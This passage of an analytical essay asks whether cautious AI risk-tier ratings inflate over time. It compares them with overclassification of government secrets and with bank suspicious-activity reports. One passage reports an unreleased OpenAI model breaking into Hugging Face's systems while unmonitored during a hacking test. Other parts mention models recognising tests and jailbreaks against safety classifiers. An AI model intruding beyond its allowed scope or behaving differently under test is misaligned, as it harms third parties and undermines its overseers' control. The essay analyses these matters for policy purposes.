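# Do cautious AI risk ratings inflate over time? Evidence from the overclassification of government secrets

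## How secrecy levels and AI risk tiers work

A tier is a named level of risk or sensitivity with fixed requirements attached, such as Top Secret for a government document or "High" for an AI model. Tier inflation occurs when an institution places a growing share of items in a high tier without a matching rise in their true risk. Critics of US government secrecy have complained for decades that officials classify too much information and classify it at too high a level. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have set up tier systems. When tests leave a model's tier uncertain, several of these companies choose the higher one.

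Choosing the higher tier when in doubt is easy to defend in a single case. Rating a harmless model too high costs money and annoys customers, while rating a dangerous one too low could get people killed. It is unclear whether the same rule makes the scale less useful when people apply it for years. The top tier might fill with harmless items until staff stop taking it seriously, or until managers loosen its requirements because they cannot afford them for everything. The scale might also stay useful as the top tier fills, because AI models are growing more capable and more of them may be dangerous enough to belong there.

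### The three secrecy levels

Presidents, much more than Congress, have written the US rules on official secrets. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009), a study for the Congressional Research Service, traces the presidential orders from Franklin Roosevelt's first in 1940 to the one Barack Obama signed in December 2009. The secrecy scale has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret.

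Under Obama's Executive Order 13526, an official chooses the level by estimating how unauthorized disclosure would affect national security. Information is Confidential if the official could reasonably expect disclosure to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order sets no numerical thresholds between the levels, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage but need not quantify it. Each label is a forecast of the damage from a disclosure that the label is meant to prevent, so later evidence seldom shows whether the forecast was right. Documents at higher levels must be stored more securely, and fewer people are cleared to read them.

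Only the president, the vice president, the heads of certain agencies and the officials to whom they delegate the authority may make that forecast. This group has grown at times. Kosar recounts that Harry Truman extended the authority to non-military agencies in 1951 and that George W. Bush added the vice president in 2003.

When an authorized official first decides that a piece of information is secret, the decision is called original classification. Many more government employees and contractors do derivative classification, which means marking a new document secret because it repeats or draws on information already classified. Suppose an authorized official decides that the range of a new radar is Secret. An engineer on the project, who has no classification authority, later writes a budget memo that mentions the range. The engineer must mark the memo Secret too, without estimating the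 damage from disclosure again.

### Safety frameworks

The AI counterpart of the executive order is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance in biology or hacking, at which the developer has to protect a model more strongly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes these thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations".

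A framework is essentially a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to put a particular safeguard in place if a model reaches a particular ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that if the safeguard is not ready, the developer should commit to pausing development or deployment until it is.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical risk if it helps a novice create a known threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI runs tests designed to detect that ability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards for the model. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must secure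 it against theft and guard it against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Unlike the secrecy levels, these thresholds describe what a model can do, and only indirectly the damage that could result. OpenAI does, however, define "severe harm" in numbers, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

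OpenAI was still using both the High and Critical levels on September 1, 2026, when it assigned its first Critical rating, for hacking ability. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the meanings of the levels may change.

Anthropic's risk tiers are called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-2 was the baseline, with security that could likely stop most opportunistic attackers; ASL-3 called for strong protection against thieves not backed by a state, and ASL-4 for protection against states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps ASLs only as names for the safeguards already in place on existing models. For future abilities, the company has dropped fixed lists of controls,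 which it found "overly rigid", and instead asks what safety argument a developer should be able to make.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still centers on Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

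How firmly these frameworks bind companies is disputed. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best, Anthropic's, earned 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the commitments were qualified by phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so an outsider can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. California nevertheless now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

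### The doubt rule

Tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive. A model may do well on written virology questions, for example, while nobody knows whether it would help a beginner do lab work. A doubt rule is the instruction for choosing a tier in such cases. It can favor the higher or the lower tier, and US presidents have issued secrecy orders with both kinds of rule.

The clearest AI example comes from Anthropic's 2025 policy. The company committed to showing that each new model was sufficiently far below the relevant thresholds. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. This rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. It also requires a margin, so a model could receive the stronger safeguards even if every expert agreed that it fell slightly short of the threshold. The July 2026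 version has no such sentence. Instead, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" against catastrophic risk at each threshold, but says it cannot promise to follow this recommendation alone.

Google DeepMind instead builds in a margin by setting alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment, which may or may not lead to a higher rating. If the model is still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold rather than raise the rating.

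A high rating can be precautionary, meaning that the developer cannot rule the tier out, or confirmed, meaning that the developer judges the evidence to show that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's Astra model went from a precautionary rating to a confirmed one within a month. In August 2026 the company could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Other doubts have lasted longer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

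### Four things that "inflation" runs together

People who complain that ratings have inflated may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The examples below are invented.

Over-rating means placing an individual model in a higher tier than its true capability or risk warrants. Suppose a company cannot tell whether its new model would help a beginner make a nerve agent, so it rates the model High. A careful trial a year later shows that beginners did no better with the model than with a search engine. The rating was too high, though it may have been the right decision given the evidence at the time. The government equivalent is overclassification, which means marking information as secret, or at a higher level of secrecy, when the official criteria do not justify it.

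Tier inflation is a rise in overclassification over time. For example, a ministry might write 1,000 reports a year, of which 100 would do serious damage if they leaked. In the first year, its officials mark those 100 Secret, along with 50 harmless ones. Ten years later they mark 400 Secret, although the number of dangerous reports is still 100. If they had kept marking 150 every year, a third of the Secret reports would have been overclassified each year, but there would have been no inflation.

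Dilution is the weakening of a tier's requirements. For example, a company might at first release a High model only after an outside team has spent three months attacking its safeguards. Five models later, it might require only two weeks of attacks by its own staff. A High rating then leads to less rigorous testing than before, even though the tier's name and the number of models in it have not changed.

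High ratings can also become more common because risk has grown. For example, a company might release ten models in one year and ten in another. If thorough trials show that two of the first ten and eight of the second ten could guide a beginner through making a weapon, the share of High ratings rises from 20% to 80% and every rating is correct.

A rise in High ratings could reflect either real growth in risk or tier inflation. Telling them apart requires an independent measure of true risk, which people lack when they resort to a doubt rule. The secrecy record has a similar gap. A Defense Department commission under the retired general Richard Stilwell concluded in 1985 that officials seemed to be classifying too much, and much of it "at higher levels than is warranted". But Kosar reports that the commission found no verifiable figures for how much classified material the department and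 its contractors produced each year. Its conclusion supports a charge of overclassification but can't show inflation, which would require counts from at least two dates.

The ministry example also shows that a cautious doubt rule does not produce inflation by itself. If the rule is applied evenly to a steady stream of items, the surplus of high ratings stays steady too. The share of high ratings climbs only if something else changes, such as more cases becoming doubtful or old labels spreading to new items. There is some sign of growing doubt in AI. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for the automation of AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Bengio and colleagues write that testing in general has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.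 But a threshold also becomes harder to rule out as models get closer to it. Part of the growth in doubt is therefore growth in risk, and nobody has measured how much.

### Why compare AI models with government secrets

Officials who classify information face much the same task as a company's safety staff. Both must assign an uncertain harm to one of a few fixed tiers, usually before anyone can observe the harm. Officials have been doing this for far longer. The US armed forces had formal rules for protecting information in 1869, and the presidential system dates from 1940, whereas Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The secrecy record is also larger. Kosar notes that when Obama replaced the classification order in 2009, he told agencies to make a backlog of 400 million pages available to the public within four years. A company rates only a handful of models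 a year, too few to distinguish a trend from chance. Presidents have also rewritten the doubt rule several times, so researchers can compare classification under different rules, which they cannot yet do for AI ratings.

The most obvious limit of the comparison is that the two labels do different things. A secrecy marking hides the information, including most of the evidence an outsider would need to dispute the marking, whereas an AI rating triggers safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it with at least some of the test results. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and must disclose any redactions. To the extent that secrecy labels have multiplied because outsiders could not check them, AI ratings will not necessarily do the same.

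## What a cautious rule does to the information in a label

A developer that chooses the higher tier when in doubt accepts more false alarms (harmless models rated High) to get fewer misses (dangerous models rated Low). Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, provides a way to calculate how this trade-off affects the information in the label.

Suppose a company tests every new model for dangerous ability and gives it a single score. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the test is noisy. A safe model may score high because it memorized some of the questions, and a dangerous one may score low because the testers prompted it poorly. On a chart of many models' scores, the safe and dangerous models would form two overlapping humps. The company picks a cut-off and rates every model above it High and every other model Low. A hit is a dangerous model rated High.

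Lowering the cut-off turns some misses into hits, but it also adds false alarms. Only a better test, which moves the two humps further apart, can reduce misses and false alarms at once. A rule that favors the higher tier in cases of doubt in effect makes the company set a low cut-off, and it leaves the humps where they are.

### When it pays to choose the higher tier

How low the cut-off should be depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the company knows about it. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the company rates the model High, it risks a false alarm, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it rates the model Low, it risks a miss, and its expected cost is *p* × *M*. High is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

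*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a High rating is a 1/51 chance of danger, or about 2%. The company should give that rating even to a model it thinks is 97% likely to be safe. So even if most of its High models turn out to be harmless, that doesn't show it made a mistake.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody can estimate *p* well. Aviation regulators can require that the chance of a catastrophic failure stay below one in a billion per flight-hour, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judge that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide whether a model meets a limit like that, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A company that can't tell a 1% chance of danger from a 4% chance can't tell whether a model is above the 2% line. If its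 tests are never good enough to push *p* below 2%, the rule puts every model in the High tier.

The formula also treats each model separately. It assumes that one more false alarm leaves the value of all the other High labels unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. Safe models' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dangerous models' scores have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. If the company rates models High when they score above 2, each dangerous model has a 31% chance of a High rating, so on average about 1.5 of the 5 get one. Each safe model has a 2.3% chance, so about 2.2 of the 95 are also rated High. The High tier then holds an average of 3.7 models, and the label's predictive value, the share of those models that are dangerous, is 42%.

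The table repeats the calculation for lower cut-offs. Its last column gives the weighted total of all the errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models in High (of 5) | Safe models in High (of 95) | Share of High that is dangerous | Share of Low that is dangerous | Mutual information (bits) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 42% | 3.6% | 0.035 | 175 |
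| 1 | 3.5 | 15.1 | 19% | 1.9% | 0.047 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 29.3 | 13% | 1.2% | 0.042 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 43.7 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.033 | 64 |
| −1 | 5.0 | 79.9 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.010 | 81 |

Lowering the cut-off makes the High label less reliable and the Low label more reliable. When the cut-off falls from 2 to 0.5, the share of High-rated models that are dangerous drops from 42% to 13%, and the share of Low-rated models that are dangerous drops from 3.6% to 1.2%. The lower cut-off is therefore better for someone who wants to know which models are safe to release widely.

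Mutual information measures both effects together. It is the average amount by which a model's label reduces uncertainty about whether the model is dangerous. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). Before anyone sees a label, *p* is 5% and the uncertainty is 0.286 bits. With the cut-off at 0.5, about a third of the models are High, each with a 13% chance of being dangerous, which leaves 0.545 bits of uncertainty. The other two thirds are Low, each with a 1.2% chance, which leaves 0.093 bits. The weighted average is 0.245 bits, so the label removes about 0.042 of the 0.286 bits that a perfect label would remove.

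Moderate caution therefore makes the label more informative. Mutual information rises from 0.035 bits at a cut-off of 2 to a peak of just under 0.05 near 1, and is still 0.042 at 0.5. It drops to 0.010 at a cut-off of −1, where the company rates 85 of the 100 models High and a High model is hardly more likely to be dangerous than one picked at random. The Low label is very reliable there, but only 15 models have it.

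Mutual information ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, though, so the most informative cut-off isn't the one that minimizes the harm from errors. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the 2% rule puts the cut-off at about 0.1, where the company rates nearly half of all models High and more than nine in ten of those are safe. The label is then slightly less informative than with a cut-off of 2, but the errors do little more than a third as much harm. Even a cut-off of −1, which leaves the label with almost no information, leads to less than half as much harm as the strict cut-off. A company can therefore be right to make its High label less informative, as long as people keep acting on it.

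### What changes over time

None of these numbers reflects a change over time. Tier inflation can be an improvement if the cut-off started too high. Suppose the company lowers its cut-off from 2 to 0.5 over several years, perhaps because a rival was embarrassed by missing a dangerous model, while 5 models in 100 remain dangerous. The number of High ratings grows from about 4 to 34 with no rise in risk. This is tier inflation by definition, but it reduces the total loss from 175 to 69.

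Ratings can also inflate under an unchanged rule if the tests get worse. For example, models might learn to recognize tests, which could shrink the gap between the average scores of safe and dangerous models from 1.5 points to 1. A company that gives a High rating to every model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous would then go from 48 High ratings to 69. Each rating would be the right decision given the evidence, but the extra High ratings would still be inflation because the number of dangerous models would be the same.

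Suppose risk really grows, so that 20 of the 100 models are dangerous instead of 5. If the cut-off stays at 0.5, the company rates 42 models High instead of 34, and the label's predictive value triples to 41%. There is no inflation in this case. But a company that follows the 2% rule would lower its cut-off to about −0.9, because any given score is now more likely to come from a dangerous model. Its High ratings would rise from 48 to 86. The growth in risk causes all 38 added ratings, but only about 15 of them go to dangerous models. So a real rise in danger can produce tier inflation as a side effect.

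Readers may respond to any of these changes by discounting the label. Suppose a security team will put in extra hours only for a model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. The team acts on High labels when the cut-off is 0.5. When the cut-off is −1, a model labelled High has a 6% chance of being dangerous, so the team ignores the label and all 5 dangerous models go without the extra protection. The cautious rule then leads to as many misses as having no tiers at all. Field studies of false alarms can test whether people really discount labels in this way.

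Discounting can cause tier inflation, although it doesn't change any ratings itself. Once readers discount a High label, applying it has few consequences for the rater. If the rater's superiors will still punish them for missing a serious risk, the rater has a strong incentive to apply the label more often, which gives readers more reason to discount it.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts modeled a version of this problem in banking. Since 1996, US banks have had to file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transaction looks like possible money laundering. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn the rule and stay just inside it. Investigators use the reports to choose their targets. The government fines banks for failing to report transactions that turn out to be laundering,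 but not for reporting innocent customers, who have included the former presidential candidate Bob Dole.

In the model, a bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring a transaction. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

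Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 26% of transactions, and 31% of those are laundering. Of the transactions with a low signal, 2.7% are laundering. The bank pays $100 to monitor a transaction and another $100 to file a report. Suppose also that the government's best investigation effort gives it a chance of uncovering the truth equal to twice the probability of laundering.

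With no fines, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. The government learns nothing from the bank, investigates every transaction, each with a 20% chance of success, and so prosecutes 20% of the laundering.

With a fine between about $29,000 and $68,000, the bank monitors transactions and reports only those with high signals. The government can now concentrate on the reported transactions, where its chance of success is 62%, and prosecute about half of all laundering.

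If the fine is above $68,000, the bank reports low signals too. When it doesn't report one, there is about a 0.15% chance that the transaction is laundering and the government finds out, so at $68,000 the expected fine equals the cost of filing a report. With a report on every transaction, the government can't tell which ones worried the bank, and it is back to prosecuting 20%. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank also spends money on monitoring and paperwork.

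Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve that shows tax revenue falling when rates get too high. The bank is applying the cost rule correctly to its own costs. A false alarm costs it $100, and a miss costs it, on average, the fine times the chance of getting caught. But every needless report also makes the other reports less useful, which hurts investigators rather than the bank.

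Takáts concludes that fines should fall as the harm from laundering rises. The government investigates harder when laundering does more harm, so an unreported transaction becomes riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. In the model's example, if the benefit of prosecuting laundering rose by half, the useful range of fines would drop to between about $19,000 and $46,000. A $50,000 fine that used to produce good reports would then produce useless ones. Takáts also concludes that the higher fines that followed the September 11 attacks may have backfired.

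The same reasoning leads him to propose lower fines and a "safe harbor" that would temporarily exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines. He would also charge banks a fee for each report, to make them pay for the damage a needless report does. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the top of the useful range from $68,000 to about $137,000, but the bottom only from $29,000 to $35,000. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, since only the incentive matters.

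The collapse depends on several assumptions. The bank can only report or stay silent, and can't say whether it is 3% or 90% suspicious. The government can never reconstruct what the bank knew, so it can't punish careless reports. Higher fines don't improve the bank's signal. The signal also has only two values, which makes the collapse sudden. With a continuous score, higher fines would gradually lower the cut-off for reporting.

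AI developers don't fit these assumptions well. Readers of their published test results can often tell whether a High rating is precautionary or confirmed, and the safeguards and delays that follow a High rating cost a developer far more than filing a form costs a bank. Officials who classify documents are more like the banks, if they are penalized mainly for leaks.

### What happened to bank reports

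Takáts found that the early US record fit his model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 for failures to file them, and $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything, to keep regulators away.

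But the prosecution figures are weak evidence. They cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious offense, so they miss reports that helped convict someone of drug trafficking or fraud. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after 2001. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009) that use of the reports was increasing.

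The number of reports has multiplied since 2004, when it was at most about 700,000. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a separate count of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, a record and 8% more than the year before. Penalties have grown too. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, although this total covers more kinds of violation than the 2004 figure.

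Banks still seem to have little reason to file fewer reports. An expert cited by Thomson Reuters had never heard of a financial institution being punished for filing too many. In Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), a former criminal investigator for the tax service recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful conduct. But more kinds of business must now file, and fraud may be more common, so the growth in reports alone can't show inflation here either.

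Data on how investigators use the reports are patchy. FinCEN counts 63.9 million searches of its database in fiscal 2025, but the database also holds other kinds of report. The tax service's criminal investigators found at least one filing on the main subject in 89% of the cases they opened. That is weak evidence of usefulness, because the more reports banks file, the more people will have one. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a filing. That share was 12%, and nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report, so the reports clearly have some use. About 91% of surveyed users of the database called the information valuable, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

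We don't know what share of suspicious activity reports prove useful, or how that share has changed. The subjects of five major FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 reports in fiscal 2025, or roughly 0.4% of the number filed. Many other agencies use the reports, so the true share is probably higher. When GAO asked for better figures in 2022, FinCEN said it could not supply comprehensive data because it was unsure how other agencies used the reports (Baumann 2022, *GAO*). Without such data, nobody can tell whether the average report is less useful than it was in 2004.

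Better usage data exist for currency transaction reports, which banks must file for any cash transaction above $10,000. Banks filed roughly 167 million of them between fiscal 2014 and 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), and law enforcement looked at about 5.4%, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Takáts's model doesn't explain this surplus, since banks use no judgment in filing these reports. The surplus is partly due to inflation. The government set the $10,000 threshold in the 1970s and never adjusted it, so it now catches much smaller transactions in real terms. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023, and the adjustment would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. A fixed capability threshold could fill a risk tier in the same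 way as ordinary models improve, though the newly flagged models really would have the capability it describes.

The most careful test of crying wolf comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. If pressure makes banks cry wolf, inspections should have led mainly to more low-quality reports. Banks did file more after an inspection, especially when the authorities then took some kind of action, but the increase included high-quality reports too. A later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), found signs that inspected banks had become better at screening as well as more diligent. Takáts's model leaves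 out that kind of learning. The result doesn't refute the model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point, because Italian penalties may have been below that point.

The findings of another Italian study seem to conflict with this. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (2022), dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues examined the years from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to use their own judgment of risk instead of fixed criteria. They conclude that false alarms probably increased and misses decreased. Their evidence is indirect because they could not observe the banks' cut-off or the misses. They estimated the cut-off from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes, and inferred the misses from a theoretical model. Still, the two studies may both be right. In the worked example, moving the cut-off from 2 to 1 adds 13 false alarms and 2 hits, and the label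 becomes more informative.

The style of enforcement may matter as well as its strength. Gara and colleagues cite a comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden of the Netherlands and the United States, which had both replaced fixed reporting criteria with judgments of risk. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where regulators relied on educating banks, but only more numerous in the United States, where regulators relied on harsh sanctions. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

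US policy has recently moved in the direction Takáts recommended, though neither measure described here is a reporting fee. In October 2025, regulators confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (Mondaq, *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*), so not filing takes less work. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible, said in a statement published by FinCEN that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs. According to the law firm Pillsbury, FinCEN would generally reserve serious supervisory action for significant or systemic failures under the proposal.

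AI may be lowering the cost of filing false alarms. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in filings that adds noise. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would lower the cost of reporting and might make fees necessary. In the invented example, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10 while monitoring still cost $100, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would also lead it to report everything.

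## Who gains and who pays when a label is too high

Officials lose little when they mark a document secret unnecessarily, as do the banks in Takáts's model when they raise a false alarm. An AI company loses more when it rates a risk too high, so we might expect it to do so less often.

### Why officials classify too much

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that argues for less secrecy, gives the fullest account of officials' motives. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) describes a system in which many pressures push officials to classify information and almost none discourage it. Goitein made the same argument to a Senate committee, with newer figures, in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023).

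Punishment is the most familiar of these pressures. An official who lets sensitive information out may face discipline or prosecution, while one who marks a harmless memo Secret has little to fear. A Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge described this imbalance in 1956, as did a House subcommittee in 1958 and the commission on the September 11 attacks in 2004. A former FBI official called it a truism that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying".

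The written penalties for overclassification have grown, but there is little sign that they are enforced. Richard Nixon's 1972 order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order allowed agencies to suspend or dismiss officials who knowingly overclassified, and Barack Obama's order extended the penalties to those who did so negligently. Yet as far as Goitein could tell in 2023, no official had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying.

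Agencies would have trouble finding such officials even if they wanted to punish them. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the small office that supervises classification across the government, visited 18 agencies in fiscal 2005. Seven had no self-inspection program, and seven others had programs that never looked at classified documents. In fiscal 2017, almost a quarter of agencies still did no document reviews. These figures indicate the chance of getting caught, but they don't measure how much the lack of punishment affects anyone's decisions.

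Lack of time also leads officials to overclassify. Stamping a document secret is quicker than deciding that it isn't, which requires reading it closely and imagining what an adversary could do with it. Former staff of the Secretary of Defense's office admitted to the Project on National Security Reform, a study Congress ordered, that under time pressure they classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision.

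Marking a document also takes very little effort. On many classified computer systems, the author picks a secrecy level from a drop-down menu that may already have a default selected. Even officials making an original classification decision don't have to write down what damage disclosure would do. Goitein and Shapiro cite the first Justice Department memo authorizing waterboarding. Somebody stamped it "Top Secret" but skipped all the other required steps, and the stamp kept the details of the interrogation program from Congress and the public for years.

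ISOO's document reviews show how careless the marking can be. In one typical year, 18% of the documents ISOO sampled had no line showing who had classified them or which source the marking came from. In fiscal 2009, ISOO found discrepancies in more than half of the documents at three-quarters of the 15 agencies it reviewed. These figures support the claim that officials mark documents in a hurry. They are much weaker evidence of how many documents should have been public, because a document with faulty paperwork can still deserve to be secret.

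Readers with a security clearance may challenge a marking they think is wrong, but few do. In fiscal 2010 the government made nearly 77 million classification decisions and received 722 formal challenges, fewer than one per 100,000 decisions. Agencies changed the marking at least partly in 16% of those cases. Some challengers wanted more secrecy, so fewer than 722 of the challenges were objections to overclassification. Challengers get no reward for winning, and they can't complain anonymously.

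Some officials classify documents to hide mistakes or misconduct. In 1947, an Atomic Energy Commission official told colleagues to mark documents on human radiation experiments "secret" if they might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits. Erwin Griswold, who as Solicitor General had asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment, not national security. The executive order forbids classifying for these reasons, but enforcing the ban would require proving what the official intended, and the official can nearly always name some possible harm to security.

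Secrecy also lets officials avoid arguing with people who might stop them. Melissa Mahle, a former CIA officer, said that classifying an operation to cut off an internal critic's access was a "tried-and-true" tactic. In the 1960s, an FBI official wrote that he had marked a memo on the wiretapping of Martin Luther King Jr. "Top Secret" to reduce the risk that a reader would leak it to King. He also worried that even the Attorney General might confront King with the material, and that the FBI would then lose its source. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, decided that the Attorney General did not need a copy. Such evidence is rare because officials seldom record improper motives.

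The evidence on status is thinner. An expert on government secrecy told Goitein and Shapiro about a general who read only papers marked "Top Secret" because anything lower "wasn't worth his time". A retired intelligence official had noticed that unclassified papers went to the bottom of the pile and that their writers lost standing. These are second-hand anecdotes, but they describe a motive that can reinforce itself. If generals ignore Secret papers, writers will mark more papers Top Secret to get them read. Top Secret papers will then stand out less, and writers will need an even more exclusive marking.

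The witnesses disagree about which motive matters most. Griswold considered embarrassment the main concern, but Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under Ronald Reagan, blamed as much as 90% of classification on agencies protecting their turf. Both men had seen a great deal of classified material, but they were offering impressions, and many of the other witnesses were retired officials or critics of the system.

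Most of these motives are also old, so they can explain a steady surplus of secrets better than a growing one. But two of the pressures could make the surplus grow, because software has made marking easier and competition for attention increases as high markings spread.

### Why a developer might rate a model high

AI developers have their own reasons to fear missing a danger. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The mistake harmed Hugging Face, made headlines and forced OpenAI to halt some of its training. If OpenAI had overestimated the model,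 it would have wasted some computing power on monitoring, and few outsiders would have heard about it.

Both high and low ratings can expose a company to legal risk. If a model contributes to a disaster, a low rating may look negligent, but a high one may be used to show that the company knew about the danger. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes a similar dilemma in Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public. A frank account of the risks would give plaintiffs' lawyers a filed document to quote, but downplaying the risks would have its own drawbacks. California's fines for violating a safety framework may also make a high rating riskier, because a company that rates a model High promises particular safeguards and can be fined if it fails to apply them. It promises less with a lower rating, although an unjustified low rating might itself violate the framework.

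A reputation for caution can be worth money, especially to a company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to" Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit what it can earn from its best models. A high rating can also bring publicity, because a model that is too dangerous for unrestricted release sounds powerful. This is the closest AI parallel to the general who read only Top Secret papers, since in both cases a higher label attracts attention.

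None of these pressures comes with a number attached. The costs of a high rating are easier to measure.

### What a high rating costs

Anthropic had to put several defenses in place when it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists real-time classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also lists slower, more powerful classifiers that look for abuse afterwards, manual vetting of customers who need unfiltered access, and outside contractors who watch black markets for ways around the defenses. Anthropic offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model answer forbidden questions across a whole subject.

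The classifiers also burden users, since they sometimes block harmless requests. That burden fell, then rose sharply for some users. The table gives the published figures, which use different units and can't be compared directly.

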